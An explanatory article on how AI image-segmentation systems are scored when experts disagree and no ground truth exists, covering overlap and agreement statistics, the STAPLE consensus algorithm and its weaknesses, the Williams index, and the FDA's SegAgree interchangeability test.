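# Judging AI decisions against the spread of expert disagreement when no ground truth exists

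## What does it mean to have no ground truth?

Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, known independently of the opinions under test. Developers usually score an AI system by comparing its outputs with such answers. For example, a program that looks for cancer on chest scans is marked correct when a later biopsy confirms its finding. For many tasks, no such answer is available. Specialists disagree when they outline a tumour, read a recording of brain activity or rate a piece of advice, and there is no further evidence to show who is right. Evaluators then have to judge the AI against the spread of the experts' answers. Most methods for this come from medical image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of an image belong to a structure such as a tumour.

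Lung nodules, small spots on a chest CT scan that may or may not be cancer, are a standard example. In *Evaluation of Lung MDCT Nodule Annotation Across Radiologists and Methods*, Meyer, Johnson and colleagues (2006) asked six radiologists to outline the same 23 nodules with each of three drawing programs, which gave 18 outlines per nodule. All six had many years of experience with such scans and were told where each nodule was, so nobody could miss one. Even so, the 95% range for a nodule's volume ran from 64% to 143% of its average. With that much variation, a doctor comparing two scans would need to see the volume change by more than 55% to be 95% confident that the nodule had grown or shrunk. This is an upper limit, since the same radiologist would normally measure both scans with the same tool. The data don't show which of the 18 outlines is correct, and pathologists rarely examine small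 nodules because surgeons never remove most of them.

### Three situations under one name

The phrase "no ground truth" covers three situations, and a panel's disagreement means something different in each.

Sometimes the truth could have been measured but wasn't. The experts' answer is then provisional, because a better test can overturn it. A biopsy, for example, can show whether a lung nodule is cancerous. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known public collection of nodule scans, which holds 1,018 scans, each read by four radiologists. Diagnoses were available for only 268 of them, and those apply to the patient as a whole rather than to a particular nodule. A better test also exists for liver lesions, which are hard to see on a CT scan unless the patient is first injected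 with a contrast agent, a dye that makes tumours stand out. *TriALS* (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) found that, in Egyptian patients, outlines drawn with the help of contrast scans covered 45% more lesion volume than outlines drawn from plain scans alone.

In other cases the truth exists but no practical procedure can establish it. A nodule in a patient's chest has some physical extent, but nobody will cut out a harmless-looking one to measure it. Engineers can build phantoms, artificial objects of known shape that they scan in place of a patient. But Warfield, Zou and Wells (2008) point out in *Validation of image segmentation by estimating rater bias and variance* that phantoms do not reproduce the full range of anatomy and image quality in clinical data. An expert's outline can still be wrong, but nobody can show by how much.

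There may also be no single right answer. The organisers of the lung collection deliberately left the word "nodule" undefined because they suspected that it covers a spectrum of abnormalities and may not name one kind of thing. Each radiologist used their own interpretation, and Armato and colleagues accept that any combination of labels from the four radiologists could be reasonable. In one scan, three radiologists outlined a single nodule where the fourth outlined two, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show who was right.

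This third situation is common outside medicine. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that replace human raters in judging the outputs of other AI systems. It calls a rating task indeterminate when several ratings of the same item can be correct. For example, raters may reasonably differ over whether a long reply is "helpful", or whether a remark is "toxic" in a given culture. Forcing each rater to pick one option hides this, so the paper proposes letting raters tick every option they find reasonable. Among five commercial models rating toxicity, the one selected using common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for indeterminacy.

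One lesion can fall into all three situations, depending on the question. A biopsy could show whether it is cancer, nobody will ever measure its exact volume, and there may be no right answer to whether it counts as one nodule or two. So it makes little sense to describe a whole dataset as having or lacking ground truth.

Published benchmarks often blur this. *CytoCrowd* (2026), a dataset of cell images, was created partly in response to the complaint that the "ground truth" in standard medical benchmarks is often several experts' annotations merged into one, which hides the ambiguity. Such an answer is more accurately called a reference standard, meaning the answer that evaluators use in place of ground truth. The experts who judged the same cases are the panel, and the set of answers they gave to one case is the expert spread. A merged "consensus" can draw on very few experts. Researchers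 who use the lung collection conventionally take the consensus to be the area that at least half of the available outlines include. Cho (2026), in *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation*, counted how many radiologists had outlined each of 2,614 nodules in the collection. All four radiologists had outlined 33.9% of them, but only one had outlined 29.2%, so the consensus for those nodules is a single radiologist's outline.

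### Measuring agreement

Work on outlines mostly uses two overlap measures. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, is the shared area divided by the total area the two outlines cover together. Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose one expert marks a square of 4 by 4 pixels and another marks a square of the same size one column to the right. Each has marked 16 pixels, they share 12, and together they cover 20, so the Dice score is 0.75 and the IoU is 0.6.

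- Dice = (2 × 12) / (16 + 16) = 0.75
- IoU = 12 / 20 = 0.60

Dice and IoU can each be calculated from the other, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). IoU is lower except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal, so a reader comparing papers needs to know which one each paper reports.

The same boundary error lowers both measures more for small objects than for large ones. If the two squares were 40 pixels wide instead of 4, the same one-column slip would give a Dice score of 0.975 and an IoU of 0.95. Cho notes that this is a documented pitfall in validating segmentation, and it matters for lung nodules, whose median diameter in that count was 7.8 mm. A low score on a tiny lesion doesn't necessarily mean the experts saw different things.

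Inter-rater agreement is how closely different experts match on the same cases. Intra-rater agreement is how closely one expert matches their own earlier answers. Fournel, Bartoli and colleagues measured both in *Difficulty Estimation for Image-Specific Medical Image Segmentation Quality Control*. Three radiologists outlined COVID-19 damage on 7,740 slices of lung scans, and the most experienced of them did it again two weeks later. The Dice score averaged 0.68 across comparisons with that radiologist's first reading, but it was 0.85 for one patient and 0.56 for another. In *The clinical impact of observer variability in lung nodule classification in children*, five radiologists read the same 15 chest scans twice, six months apart. Repeat readings are useful because an expert who cannot reproduce their own outline is unlikely to match a colleague's. Meyer's group had no repeat readings, so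 they could not tell whether a single radiologist using a single tool would have varied as much.

When the answers are labels, such as "nodule" or "no nodule", there is no area to compare and researchers count matching answers instead. The raw count can flatter the readers. Two people who each call 95% of scans clear, and who pick those scans at random, will still match on about 90% of them. Most agreement statistics therefore subtract the matches that luck would produce:

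agreement beyond chance = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is the observed share of matching answers and p_e is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The statistics differ mainly in how they calculate p_e. Cohen's kappa uses each reader's rate of saying yes and no, while Krippendorff's alpha pools the readers' answers and assumes they all share one underlying rate.

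Kappa behaves oddly when a condition is very rare or very common, as Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*. If two readers agree on 92 of 100 scans, with the eight mismatches split evenly, kappa is 0.84 when each reader calls half the scans positive but 0.16 when each calls only five positive. The low figure partly reflects real disagreement, because the readers agree on just one positive scan. One long-standing recommendation is to report agreement on positives and on negatives separately, which gives 20% and 96% in the second case.

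### Scatter, rater bias and shared bias

Two panels can have the same average Dice score but disagree in different ways. Random scatter is unpredictable variation from case to case. Rater bias is systematic, as when one radiologist always draws generous outlines. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein illustrate the difference with target practice in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book *Noise* on Maria Shriver's site. Shots that consistently land to one side of the bull's-eye show bias, perhaps from a bent gunsight, while shots scattered widely around it show noise.

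The nodule experiment separated the two statistically. When Meyer and colleagues compared where the edges of the outlines lay, differences between radiologists accounted for 15% of the variance and random error for 60%. When they compared total volumes, the radiologists' share rose to 40% and random error fell to 11%. The drawing tools accounted for most of the rest. This is probably because random errors along the boundary mostly cancel out in the total, while the errors from a habit of drawing too wide add up. Averaging over a panel likewise cancels random error, but not any bias the experts share.

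Without ground truth, a panel's answers can still show how much the experts disagree and whether one expert differs from the rest. But they can't reveal a bias that all the experts share, because experts who are wrong in the same way can agree as closely as experts who are right.

The way a study collects its answers can create shared bias. In the lung collection, the four radiologists first marked each scan alone, then saw one another's anonymous marks and revised their own. Armato and colleagues say that the final marks are correlated, and that a lesion all four missed in the first round would probably stay unmarked. Instructions can have a similar effect. In a practice round before the 2006 experiment, the organisers tried to reduce variation by telling radiologists to include every voxel (the three-dimensional version of a pixel) that the nodule affected. Some felt pressed to include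 voxels they were certain lay outside the nodule, and the organisers dropped the instruction. If they had kept it, the outlines might well have agreed better but been too large, and an AI that copied them would have scored well.

### How large the disagreement is

*IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) contains 17,684 outlines of skin lesions photographed through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining the skin. Between two and five outlines are available for each of 2,394 images. Across all pairs of outlines, the mean Dice score was 0.78, the median Dice score was 0.86, and the mean IoU was 0.68, so the average pair matched slightly better than the two small squares above. Agreement varied widely between images. About two-thirds had a mean Dice score above 0.8, but 236 images, roughly a tenth, fell below 0.5. In 23 images, the annotators' outlines did not overlap at all.

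These figures probably overstate how much dermatologists differ. Only nine of the 16 annotators were board-certified dermatologists, and novices rather than experts reviewed about 30% of the outlines. The drawing tools also varied, from tracing by hand to a fully automatic program whose result a person only had to accept. Abhishek and colleagues also merged the outlines in two standard ways, by majority vote and with STAPLE, an algorithm that gives more weight to annotators it estimates to be reliable. The two merged versions had a mean Dice score of 0.86 against each other, so an AI's score will depend somewhat on the merging rule.

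The pattern is more extreme in the liver study, where two radiologists outlined lesions in 16 cases. Their mean Dice score was 0.74 on scans with contrast and 0.57 on scans without, but hardly any single case scored near either average, because the two either matched almost perfectly or disagreed about whether a lesion was visible at all, which gives a score of zero. With so few cases, the contrast figure is also very uncertain (95% interval 0.54 to 0.93), and Elbatel and colleagues advise treating it as a rough reference range rather than a precise threshold.

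Researchers have found four main ways to score an AI when there is no ground truth. The first estimates the hidden truth from the experts' answers while also estimating how reliable each expert is, as Warfield and colleagues do. The second skips that estimate and checks whether the AI agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other. The third is more demanding: it replaces one expert with the AI and checks whether agreement within the panel gets worse. The fourth has the AI produce a set of answers and compares that set with the spread of the experts' answers. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) applies this approach to lung nodules and other structures.

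## Can the right answer be estimated from the experts' own answers?

The simplest way to combine several outlines into one is majority vote, which assigns a pixel to the object if more experts marked it than left it blank. The rule needs no settings, and anyone can check the result by hand. Hamzaoui, Montagne and colleagues (2023) describe its weaknesses in *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)*. An even number of experts can tie, so evaluators also need a tie-breaking rule. (The half-or-more rule used for the lung collection settles ties in favour of the nodule.) The vote treats each pixel separately, which can leave ragged edges or stray pixels. It also gives careless and careful experts equal weight.

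Experts can be weighted by their accuracy even when the correct answers are missing, because their accuracy can be estimated from their own answers. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) used patient records to estimate how often each observer made each kind of error, without knowing the patient's true response. An observer who usually matches the others is probably accurate, and an answer that accurate observers give is probably right, so the observers' accuracy and the correct answers can be estimated together.

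*Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*, a journal paper by Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004), applies the same idea to pixels. They first presented the method at a 2002 conference.

### How STAPLE works

STAPLE assumes that each pixel has a true label, object or background, which nobody can observe. Two numbers describe each expert. Sensitivity, p, is the share of true object pixels that the expert marks. Specificity, q, is the share of true background pixels that the expert leaves blank. An expert who draws generous outlines tends to have high sensitivity and lower specificity. The model also needs a prior, π, the probability that a pixel belongs to the object before anyone has looked at the marks.

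Evaluators could count each expert's p and q directly if they knew the true labels, and could calculate how likely each pixel is to belong to the object if they knew p and q. They know neither, so STAPLE starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations, a technique called expectation-maximization (EM). *Validation of Image Segmentation and Expert Quality with an Expectation-Maximization Algorithm* (Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2002) sets out both steps. Most of its experiments began by assuming that all the experts were equally good, and accurate but not infallible.

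The expectation step treats the current values of p and q as correct and calculates W, the probability that a pixel belongs to the object:

W = π × a / (π × a + (1 − π) × b)

Here a is the probability of this pattern of marks if the pixel is object. It is the product of p for every expert who marked the pixel and 1 − p for every expert who didn't. The probability of the same pattern if the pixel is background is b, which is the product of 1 − q for every expert who marked it and q for every expert who didn't.

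The maximization step then treats these probabilities as correct and recalculates each expert's scores:

- p = (sum of W over the pixels the expert marked) / (sum of W over all pixels)
- q = (sum of 1 − W over the pixels the expert left blank) / (sum of 1 − W over all pixels)

If every W were 0 or 1, these would be the ordinary definitions of sensitivity and specificity. The new scores feed into the next expectation step, and the cycle repeats until the numbers barely change. The output is a probability for each pixel and a sensitivity and specificity for each expert.

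### One pixel, two answers

Suppose the prior is 0.3. Experts A and B each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and expert C has 0.6 for both. A and C mark the pixel, and B leaves it blank.

| Expert | Marked the pixel? | Probability if object | Probability if background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | No | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Product | | 0.054 | 0.036 |

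W = (0.3 × 0.054) / (0.3 × 0.054 + 0.7 × 0.036) ≈ 0.39

Majority vote labels this pixel as object, by two to one. STAPLE calculates a 0.39 probability that it is object, so at the usual cut-off of 0.5, STAPLE labels it background.

Hamzaoui and colleagues use a form that makes the reason easier to see, in which each expert casts a weighted vote on a logarithmic scale. A mark adds log(p / (1 − q)) and a blank adds log((1 − p) / q), which is normally negative. A's vote is worth +2.20 and B's −2.20, so they cancel. C's is worth only +0.41, too little to overcome the −0.85 from the prior. If C were as reliable as the other two, W would be 0.79 and STAPLE's result would match the majority's.

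In the next maximization step, this pixel slightly lowers B's sensitivity, since there is a 39% chance that B missed part of the object. It also lowers the specificity of A and C, since there is a 61% chance that they marked background. C's scores became low in the same way, because C differed from the estimated truth at many pixels. So an expert's "reliability" in STAPLE measures agreement with the rest of the panel.

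### What the first tests recovered

Warfield and colleagues first tried STAPLE on digital phantoms, which are simple computer-made images with known labels. In one, a square filled about 11% of the image. One simulated expert outlined it perfectly, another drew it ten columns too far to the left, and a third drew it ten columns too far to the right. STAPLE recovered the square exactly. It gave the accurate expert perfect scores and the other two a sensitivity of 0.88. This was not a hard test. Majority vote would also have recovered the square, because at least two outlines cover every pixel inside it and at most one covers any pixel outside.

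Two simulated experts who both drew the correct outline received perfect scores, but they would have done so even if both had drawn the same wrong outline. With a single expert, the method has no second outline to compare, and the score changes with the prior. One perfect outline of the square received a sensitivity of 0.22 with a prior of 0.5 and 0.70 with a prior of 0.12.

The team then turned to real scans, which had no ground truth to check against. On a brain tumour, a segmentation program received a sensitivity of 0.91, compared with 0.90 for one expert and over 0.99 for the other two. On a prostate scan that one expert had outlined five times, the estimate differed from majority vote. It included every pixel marked in at least three outlines, plus some marked in only two, if those two were among the better ones. Changing the prior from 0.10 to 0.02 barely altered the scores. The prostate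 result confirms that the weighting can change an outline, but not that the new outline is more accurate.

### What breaks when the assumptions fail

Multiplying the experts' probabilities together is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose two experts with scores of 0.9 both mark a pixel, and the prior is 0.3. STAPLE gives a probability of 0.97, but if the second expert had copied the first, the correct figure would be 0.79. In *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?*, Renjie He (2026) points out that experts trained at the same institution may share habits, and that programs run on the same image may fail in the same way. Such shared errors make STAPLE overconfident. Most later variants address other problems, though Landman, Wan and colleagues (2010), in *Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation with Incomplete, Over-complete, and Ancillary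 Data*, adapted STAPLE to panels with missing or repeated outlines, and Warfield and colleagues later built a separate model of each expert's bias and variance.

STAPLE also assumes that an expert is equally good everywhere in the image. In one of He's simulations, three raters were accurate on the left half and poor on the right, and three others were the reverse. Majority vote reached a Dice score of 0.79 against the known truth, while STAPLE, which gave each rater one average score for the whole image, reached 0.50. Spatial STAPLE, a 2012 variant by Asman and Landman, estimates separate scores for each neighbourhood to handle this situation, but it reached only 0.44. It stabilises the local estimates by blending them with the rater's overall score, which was misleading here. Asman and Landman had found clear benefits on head-and-neck scans, so the failure may be specific to the amount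 of blending.

The prior and the size of the image can matter as much as the experts. ITK, a software library for image analysis, sets the prior to the average fraction of the image that the experts marked. Cropping the image more tightly around the object therefore raises the prior. In the worked example, any prior above 0.4 would change the pixel's label to "object" if the experts' scores stayed the same.

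The scores change, however, with the amount of background. An expert who wrongly marks 100 pixels has a specificity of 0.9 if the background contains 1,000 pixels, but 0.999 if it contains 100,000. If three such experts each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and only one marks a given pixel, then with an even prior the probability that the pixel belongs to the object is 0.10 in the small image and 0.90 in the large one, even though the experts' outlines are the same. Hamzaoui and colleagues proved that without a prior, STAPLE's outline approaches the union of all the experts' outlines as the background grows. A prior that falls as the background grows offsets this only partly. They recommend that researchers at least report the size of the region on which they ran STAPLE.

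Van Leemput and Sabuncu published the most damaging analysis in 2014, *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth*. They showed mathematically that with many raters, or with large areas on which all raters agree, STAPLE reduces to counting how many raters marked each point, regardless of which raters they were, and applying one cut-off to the whole image. To test this, they took hand-drawn outlines of ten brain structures from up to 37 people's scans, warped them onto each of 20 other people's scans, and treated each warped outline as a rater. When the analysis covered the whole image, a count of marks reproduced STAPLE's outline almost perfectly, with a Dice score of at least 0.99. The cut-off was well below half the raters. With five raters, two marks were typically enough, and with 37 raters the cut-off was about 14%.

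One repair is to run STAPLE only on the disputed pixels and accept the unanimous ones as they are. *Label Fusion Strategy Selection* does this and reports that it significantly improves STAPLE's results. In the 2014 experiment, it also stopped STAPLE from simply counting marks when there were five raters, but it exposed another weakness. If the prior is close to 0.5, the outlines fit equally well with a solution in which object and background are swapped and every rater is usually wrong. With five raters, STAPLE missed the best-fitting solution in 55% of cases, and in 46% the prior favoured the swapped one. Building into the model an expectation that raters are better than chance prevented the swap. Even then, restarting the algorithm from other values found a better-fitting solution in 23% of the five-rater cases, because EM can settle on a solution that fits better than similar ones but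 is not the best overall.

Small objects seem to be a particular problem. He simulated panels of five raters outlining ever smaller shapes:

| Share of the image that is object | Majority vote (Dice) | STAPLE (Dice) |
|---|---|---|
| 29.1% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 9.3% | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| 4.9% | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 0.5% | 0.56 | 0.05 |

He attributes the collapse to the small number of object pixels, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate. The simulated raters also scattered false marks at random across the background. Real experts mostly err near the boundary, so the drop would probably be less severe in practice. The paper also reports that 95% of starting points led to a suboptimal solution, whatever the size of the panel. That figure deserves less weight because each test used 20 starting points, and 95% is what results whenever one of the 20 comes out best.

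Other variants change what goes into the estimate. Akhondi-Asl and Warfield (2012), in *Estimation of the prior distribution of ground truth in the STAPLE algorithm*, estimate the prior from data. *iSTAPLE* adds the brightness of the image, which STAPLE ignores. He trained a neural network on images and outlines together. It scored 0.999, against 0.84 for majority vote, but it learned from the true labels of simulated images, and an evaluator without ground truth has no such labels. Hamzaoui and colleagues drop the model of expert performance. They look for the outline with the smallest total squared distance from the experts' outlines, using a distance that ignores the background. The resulting outlines are usually larger than those from majority vote and smaller than those from STAPLE.

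For a typical panel of three to ten experts, majority vote is a reasonable default, as He recommends. With large panels, STAPLE adds little beyond a different cut-off, and with small ones, its estimates of each expert's reliability are often unstable. This evidence comes from simulated raters and warped outlines, so human panels may behave differently.

### Should the AI help to build the reference?

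Warfield and colleagues designed STAPLE to accept outlines from people or programs, so evaluators can add the AI to the panel and compare its sensitivity and specificity with the experts'. This treats the AI and the experts equally, but the AI's outlines then affect the estimated right answer used to score it. That estimate also changes with each AI tested, which makes it harder to compare two systems. If several similar programs are added, they could outweigh the experts by agreeing with one another.

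Leaving the AI out creates the opposite problem if the experts are scored against a reference built from their own answers. Suppose three experts label the disputed pixels by tossing coins. Whenever they split, two of the three match the majority, so on average an expert is scored as correct two-thirds of the time. An AI that also tosses a coin matches the majority only half the time, so the experts score higher even though they are no more accurate.

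In *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a STAPLE reference from three physicians' outlines of brain tumours in 20 patients. Two of the physicians had Dice scores of 0.95 and 0.97 against it, the third scored 0.79 and the AI scored 0.84. The same physicians then compared pairs of outlines without knowing who had drawn them, and never judged their own. They preferred the AI's outline to a colleague's in 81% to 87% of comparisons. After adjustment for differences between raters and patients, the estimated chance of preferring the AI was only about 55%, so its advantage may be slight. Even so, the comparisons did not show the large lead that two of the physicians had on Dice. Han and colleagues explain that when two physicians agree closely, they pull the reference towards their shared way of drawing,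 so anyone who draws differently scores lower.

It is fairer to score each expert against a reference built only from the others' answers. *Semiautomated segmentation of head and neck cancers in 18F-FDG PET scans* did this with three experts, combining the four manual outlines that the other two had drawn. An AI scored against the same reduced panels would face the same conditions as the experts. However, the reference is weaker, because four outlines by two people are not four independent opinions. He notes that STAPLE needs at least three independent raters unless it has strong prior information.

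### Choosing a pass mark

Even with a good reference, the evaluator must choose two numbers. The first is the probability at which a pixel counts as part of the object. A cut-off of 0.5 is the natural choice, but *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* used 0.95 and *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* used 0.999. A stricter cut-off can only shrink the reference outline, so the same AI outline may look too large under a strict cut-off and about right under a looser one.

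Majority vote and STAPLE also don't determine what score counts as good enough. *Automated Quality-Controlled Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance Pericardial Fat Quantification* follows the common convention that a Dice score below 0.6 is poor, 0.6 to 0.8 is medium, and 0.8 or more is good. Experts often miss these thresholds. In *Automatic Kidney Image Segmentation During Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, only 73% of one senior surgeon's outlines and 72% of another's scored above 0.8.

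A single pass mark also can't suit every structure. Östensson and Jonsson (2026), in *Evaluation of AI‐based segmentation and synthetic CT generation for MRI‐only prostate radiotherapy*, scored a commercial AI against a STAPLE reference merged from five experts' segmentations. The AI's mean Dice score was 0.92 for the bladder, 0.90 for the prostate and 0.86 for the rectum, but 0.76 for the much smaller seminal vesicles and 0.72 for the penile bulb, which is also much smaller. A pass mark of 0.8 would reject the AI on the last two, even though its scores on them largely overlapped with the experts' own. To judge whether 0.72 is a bad score, an evaluator has to know how closely the experts match one another on the same organ, which can be measured without a merged reference.

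## Does the AI agree with the experts as well as they agree with each other?

The simplest way to put an AI's score in context is to report how well the experts agree with one another on the same cases. Han and colleagues did this in their brain tumour study, using a second physician's outlines to show how much two physicians normally differ. They describe all their scores as measures of agreement because nobody knows the correct outline. Several methods turn this comparison into a single number, and they need no reference standard because they compare the AI with each expert separately instead of merging the experts' answers.

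### The Williams index

The oldest of these methods dates from 1976, when G. W. Williams published an index for comparing one rater with a group of others. Chalana and Kim applied it to computer-drawn boundaries in medical images in 1997. The index is a ratio of two averages:

Williams index = (mean agreement between the AI and each expert) / (mean agreement between pairs of experts)

A value of 1 means that the AI agrees with the experts exactly as well as they agree with each other, and a higher value means it agrees with them better. Any measure of agreement will do, including the Dice score. Suppose three experts and an AI outline the same tumour:

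| Pair of experts | Dice | AI and expert | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | AI and A | 0.82 |
| A and C | 0.84 | AI and B | 0.86 |
| B and C | 0.88 | AI and C | 0.78 |
| Mean | 0.84 | Mean | 0.82 |

The index is 0.82 / 0.84 = 0.976, so the AI is slightly below 1. The same calculation for each expert against the other two gives 0.93 for A, 1.00 for B and 1.08 for C. A pass mark of 1 would therefore reject A as well as the AI. At least one expert in every panel must score 1 or below, because the experts can't all agree with their colleagues more than average. An index just under 1 therefore doesn't mean that the AI is outside the experts' range. Substitution tests address the separate question of whether the AI could replace A.

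The index also depends on whether the evaluator counts agreement or disagreement. In this example the AI has 2.4% less agreement than the experts, but 12.5% more disagreement (0.18 compared with 0.16). These two percentages differ more when agreement is high. If the experts agree with each other at 0.98 and the AI agrees with them at 0.96, the index is still 0.98, although the AI's disagreement is twice theirs. Readers therefore need both averages as well as the index.

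Ronchetti, Jud and colleagues (2019) used the index on eye scans in *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection*. The choroid is a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, and it thins as severe short-sightedness develops. Their program estimates how far the choroid's outer boundary has moved between two scans of the same eye. The movements are tiny, and there is no other precise way to measure them in a living eye. Six ophthalmologists traced the boundary for 90 Chinese subjects aged 8 to 18, whose two scans were 3 to 14 months apart. At least three of the six traced each pair of scans.

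The experts' indexes averaged 0.9992. Ronchetti and colleagues calculated the program's index six times, leaving out a different expert each time, and it ranged from 1.013 to 1.039, so the result didn't depend on any one expert. This range is not a confidence interval, because the patients were the same each time. They also compared the program and each expert with the average of the remaining experts. The program's errors were significantly smaller, which they took as evidence that it was better than the experts at detecting changes in thickness.

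### A difference with a confidence interval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, now offers developers a tool that subtracts the two averages instead of dividing them. Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, in *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device* (2025), set out the method. They start from a 2014 measure by Obuchowski and colleagues, which compares numerical readings from two imaging tests by their average squared difference. For outlines, Hu and colleagues replace the squared difference with 1 minus the Dice score:

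δ = mean(1 − Dice) between the AI and each expert − mean(1 − Dice) between pairs of experts

In the tumour example, δ = 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02. A δ of zero means the AI agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, and a positive δ means it agrees less well.

One image says little, so the evaluator calculates δ for each image and averages the results. Both halves of the subtraction come from the same image, so a difficult scan that lowers everyone's agreement largely cancels out. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

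δ ± 1.96 × S / √n

where n is the number of images and S is the standard deviation of δ from one image to the next. The team's manuscript prints this formula without the √n, but its own results show that this is a slip. They tested an AI on 124 lung images and found a difference of 0.072, with an interval from 0.058 to 0.086. That interval fits the formula with √n if S is about 0.08. Without √n, the interval would run from −0.08 to 0.23. It would include zero, and the study's conclusion would be reversed. As a check, the team also used a bootstrap, which redraws the set of images at random many times and looks at how much the average moves. It gave nearly the same interval, 0.058 to 0.087.

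The lung images came from the public nodule collection that Armato and colleagues described. Hu and colleagues trained a U-Net, a common type of neural network, on majority-vote outlines from 70% of the patients. They tested it on one image from each of 124 other patients. The mean Dice score was 0.76 among the four radiologists and 0.69 between the radiologists and the network. Since the whole interval lies above zero, they concluded that the network was not interchangeable with the panel. They built the network only to illustrate the method, and they warn against drawing conclusions about such networks in general.

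The choice of images probably made the test harder for the network. The team kept only nodules where every pair of radiologists' outlines overlapped by at least one pixel. This excluded cases where one radiologist saw a nodule and another saw nothing, which are common in this collection and would have lowered the panel's agreement.

### How often the test is wrong

A test of this kind can indicate a difference when the AI and the experts are alike, which should happen about 5% of the time with a 95% interval, or it can miss a real difference. Hu and colleagues measured both error rates in simulations, where they could decide in advance whether the AI was like the experts.

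The first simulation drew Dice scores directly from statistical distributions, without making any outlines. It covered 1,288 combinations of settings, each with 1,000 simulated datasets of 400 images and panels of two or three readers. When the AI's scores had the same average and spread as the experts', the test gave false alarms in 3.8% to 7.0% of datasets with panels of three. It almost never missed a real difference, and the highest miss rate listed for panels of three was 3.6%. But the smallest difference tested was 0.05, which is easy to detect with so many images. If δ varied as much as it did in the lung study, 400 images would give an interval of about ±0.008.

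Two real Dice scores that involve the same outline tend to rise and fall together, and this simulation might not capture that link. For the second simulation, the team therefore started with circles as the true outlines and randomly stretched them, shifted them and added spikes to imitate 3 to 9 readers and a device. The device and the readers counted as alike if their distortions came from the same range. False alarms averaged 6.5%, ranging from 3% to 10% across the nine types of panel.

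When the distortions came from different ranges, the test missed the difference 7% of the time on average, but this rate varied widely. Some devices with different distortion ranges hardly differed on Dice. For example, one panel's outlines matched each other at 0.88 and another's at 0.87. The miss rate also rose from about 1% when the readers' outlines were never shifted to about 12% when they were shifted by up to three pixels. A panel that agrees closely therefore gives a more sensitive test. Hu and colleagues warn against exploiting this by choosing experts who all trained at one institution, since such close agreement would be unrealistic. They suggest adding images instead of experts.

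None of the simulated devices was systematically biased. Each was as likely to draw an outline too wide as too narrow, and as likely to shift it left as right. The error rates therefore don't show how well the test works on an AI that always draws outlines too large.

In *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device* (2026), the team extended the method to the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are where they differ most. The false alarm rate again stayed close to 5% in most settings. Sometimes only one of the two measures, Dice or the Hausdorff distance, detected a difference, so the team recommends checking both.

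In May 2026, the FDA listed the method in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* as a tool called SegAgree. SegAgree takes the Dice scores for every pair and returns the mean difference with its interval. The FDA recommends it especially when a conventional Dice score is borderline and hard to interpret. The agency limits the tool to medical image segmentation and also notes that the method treats the readers as fixed, so the interval shows how much the result might change with other images, but not with other experts. If four other radiologists had outlined the same 124 nodules, the difference might have fallen outside the interval.

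### No detected difference is not equivalence

Hu and colleagues caution against concluding that the AI is as good as the experts when the interval includes zero, because a small or noisy study can miss a large difference. Suppose an AI's true shortfall is 0.04 and δ varies as much as it did in the lung study. With 124 images, a typical interval would be 0.026 to 0.054, which shows that the AI agrees with the experts less well than they agree with each other. With 10 images, it would be about −0.01 to 0.09, which includes zero. If that counted as a pass, developers could improve their chances of passing by testing fewer images.

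*A fast and fully-automated deep-learning approach for accurate hemorrhage segmentation* comes close to this mistake. It compares human–human with human–machine agreement for three raters on 10 brain scans, and proposes that the program performs at an expert's level if the two sets of scores can be shown to come from the same distribution. An ordinary test for a difference can't show that, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

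To show that an AI is good enough, the evaluator has to say how much worse than the experts it may be. This is the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that the test still accepts. The AI passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin, so a study that is too small counts against it. With a margin of 0.05, the two tests can give opposite answers:

| δ and its 95% interval | Is there a detectable difference? | Is the AI within the margin? |
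|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) | No | Not shown |
| 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) | Yes | Yes |
| 0.072 (0.058 to 0.086), the lung study | Yes | No |

The FDA presents the lack of a predefined cut-off as an advantage of SegAgree. SegAgree can detect a difference without one, but a claim of equivalence needs a margin, which is a cut-off. This margin may be easier to justify than a pass mark for the Dice score itself, since zero has a clear meaning for any organ.

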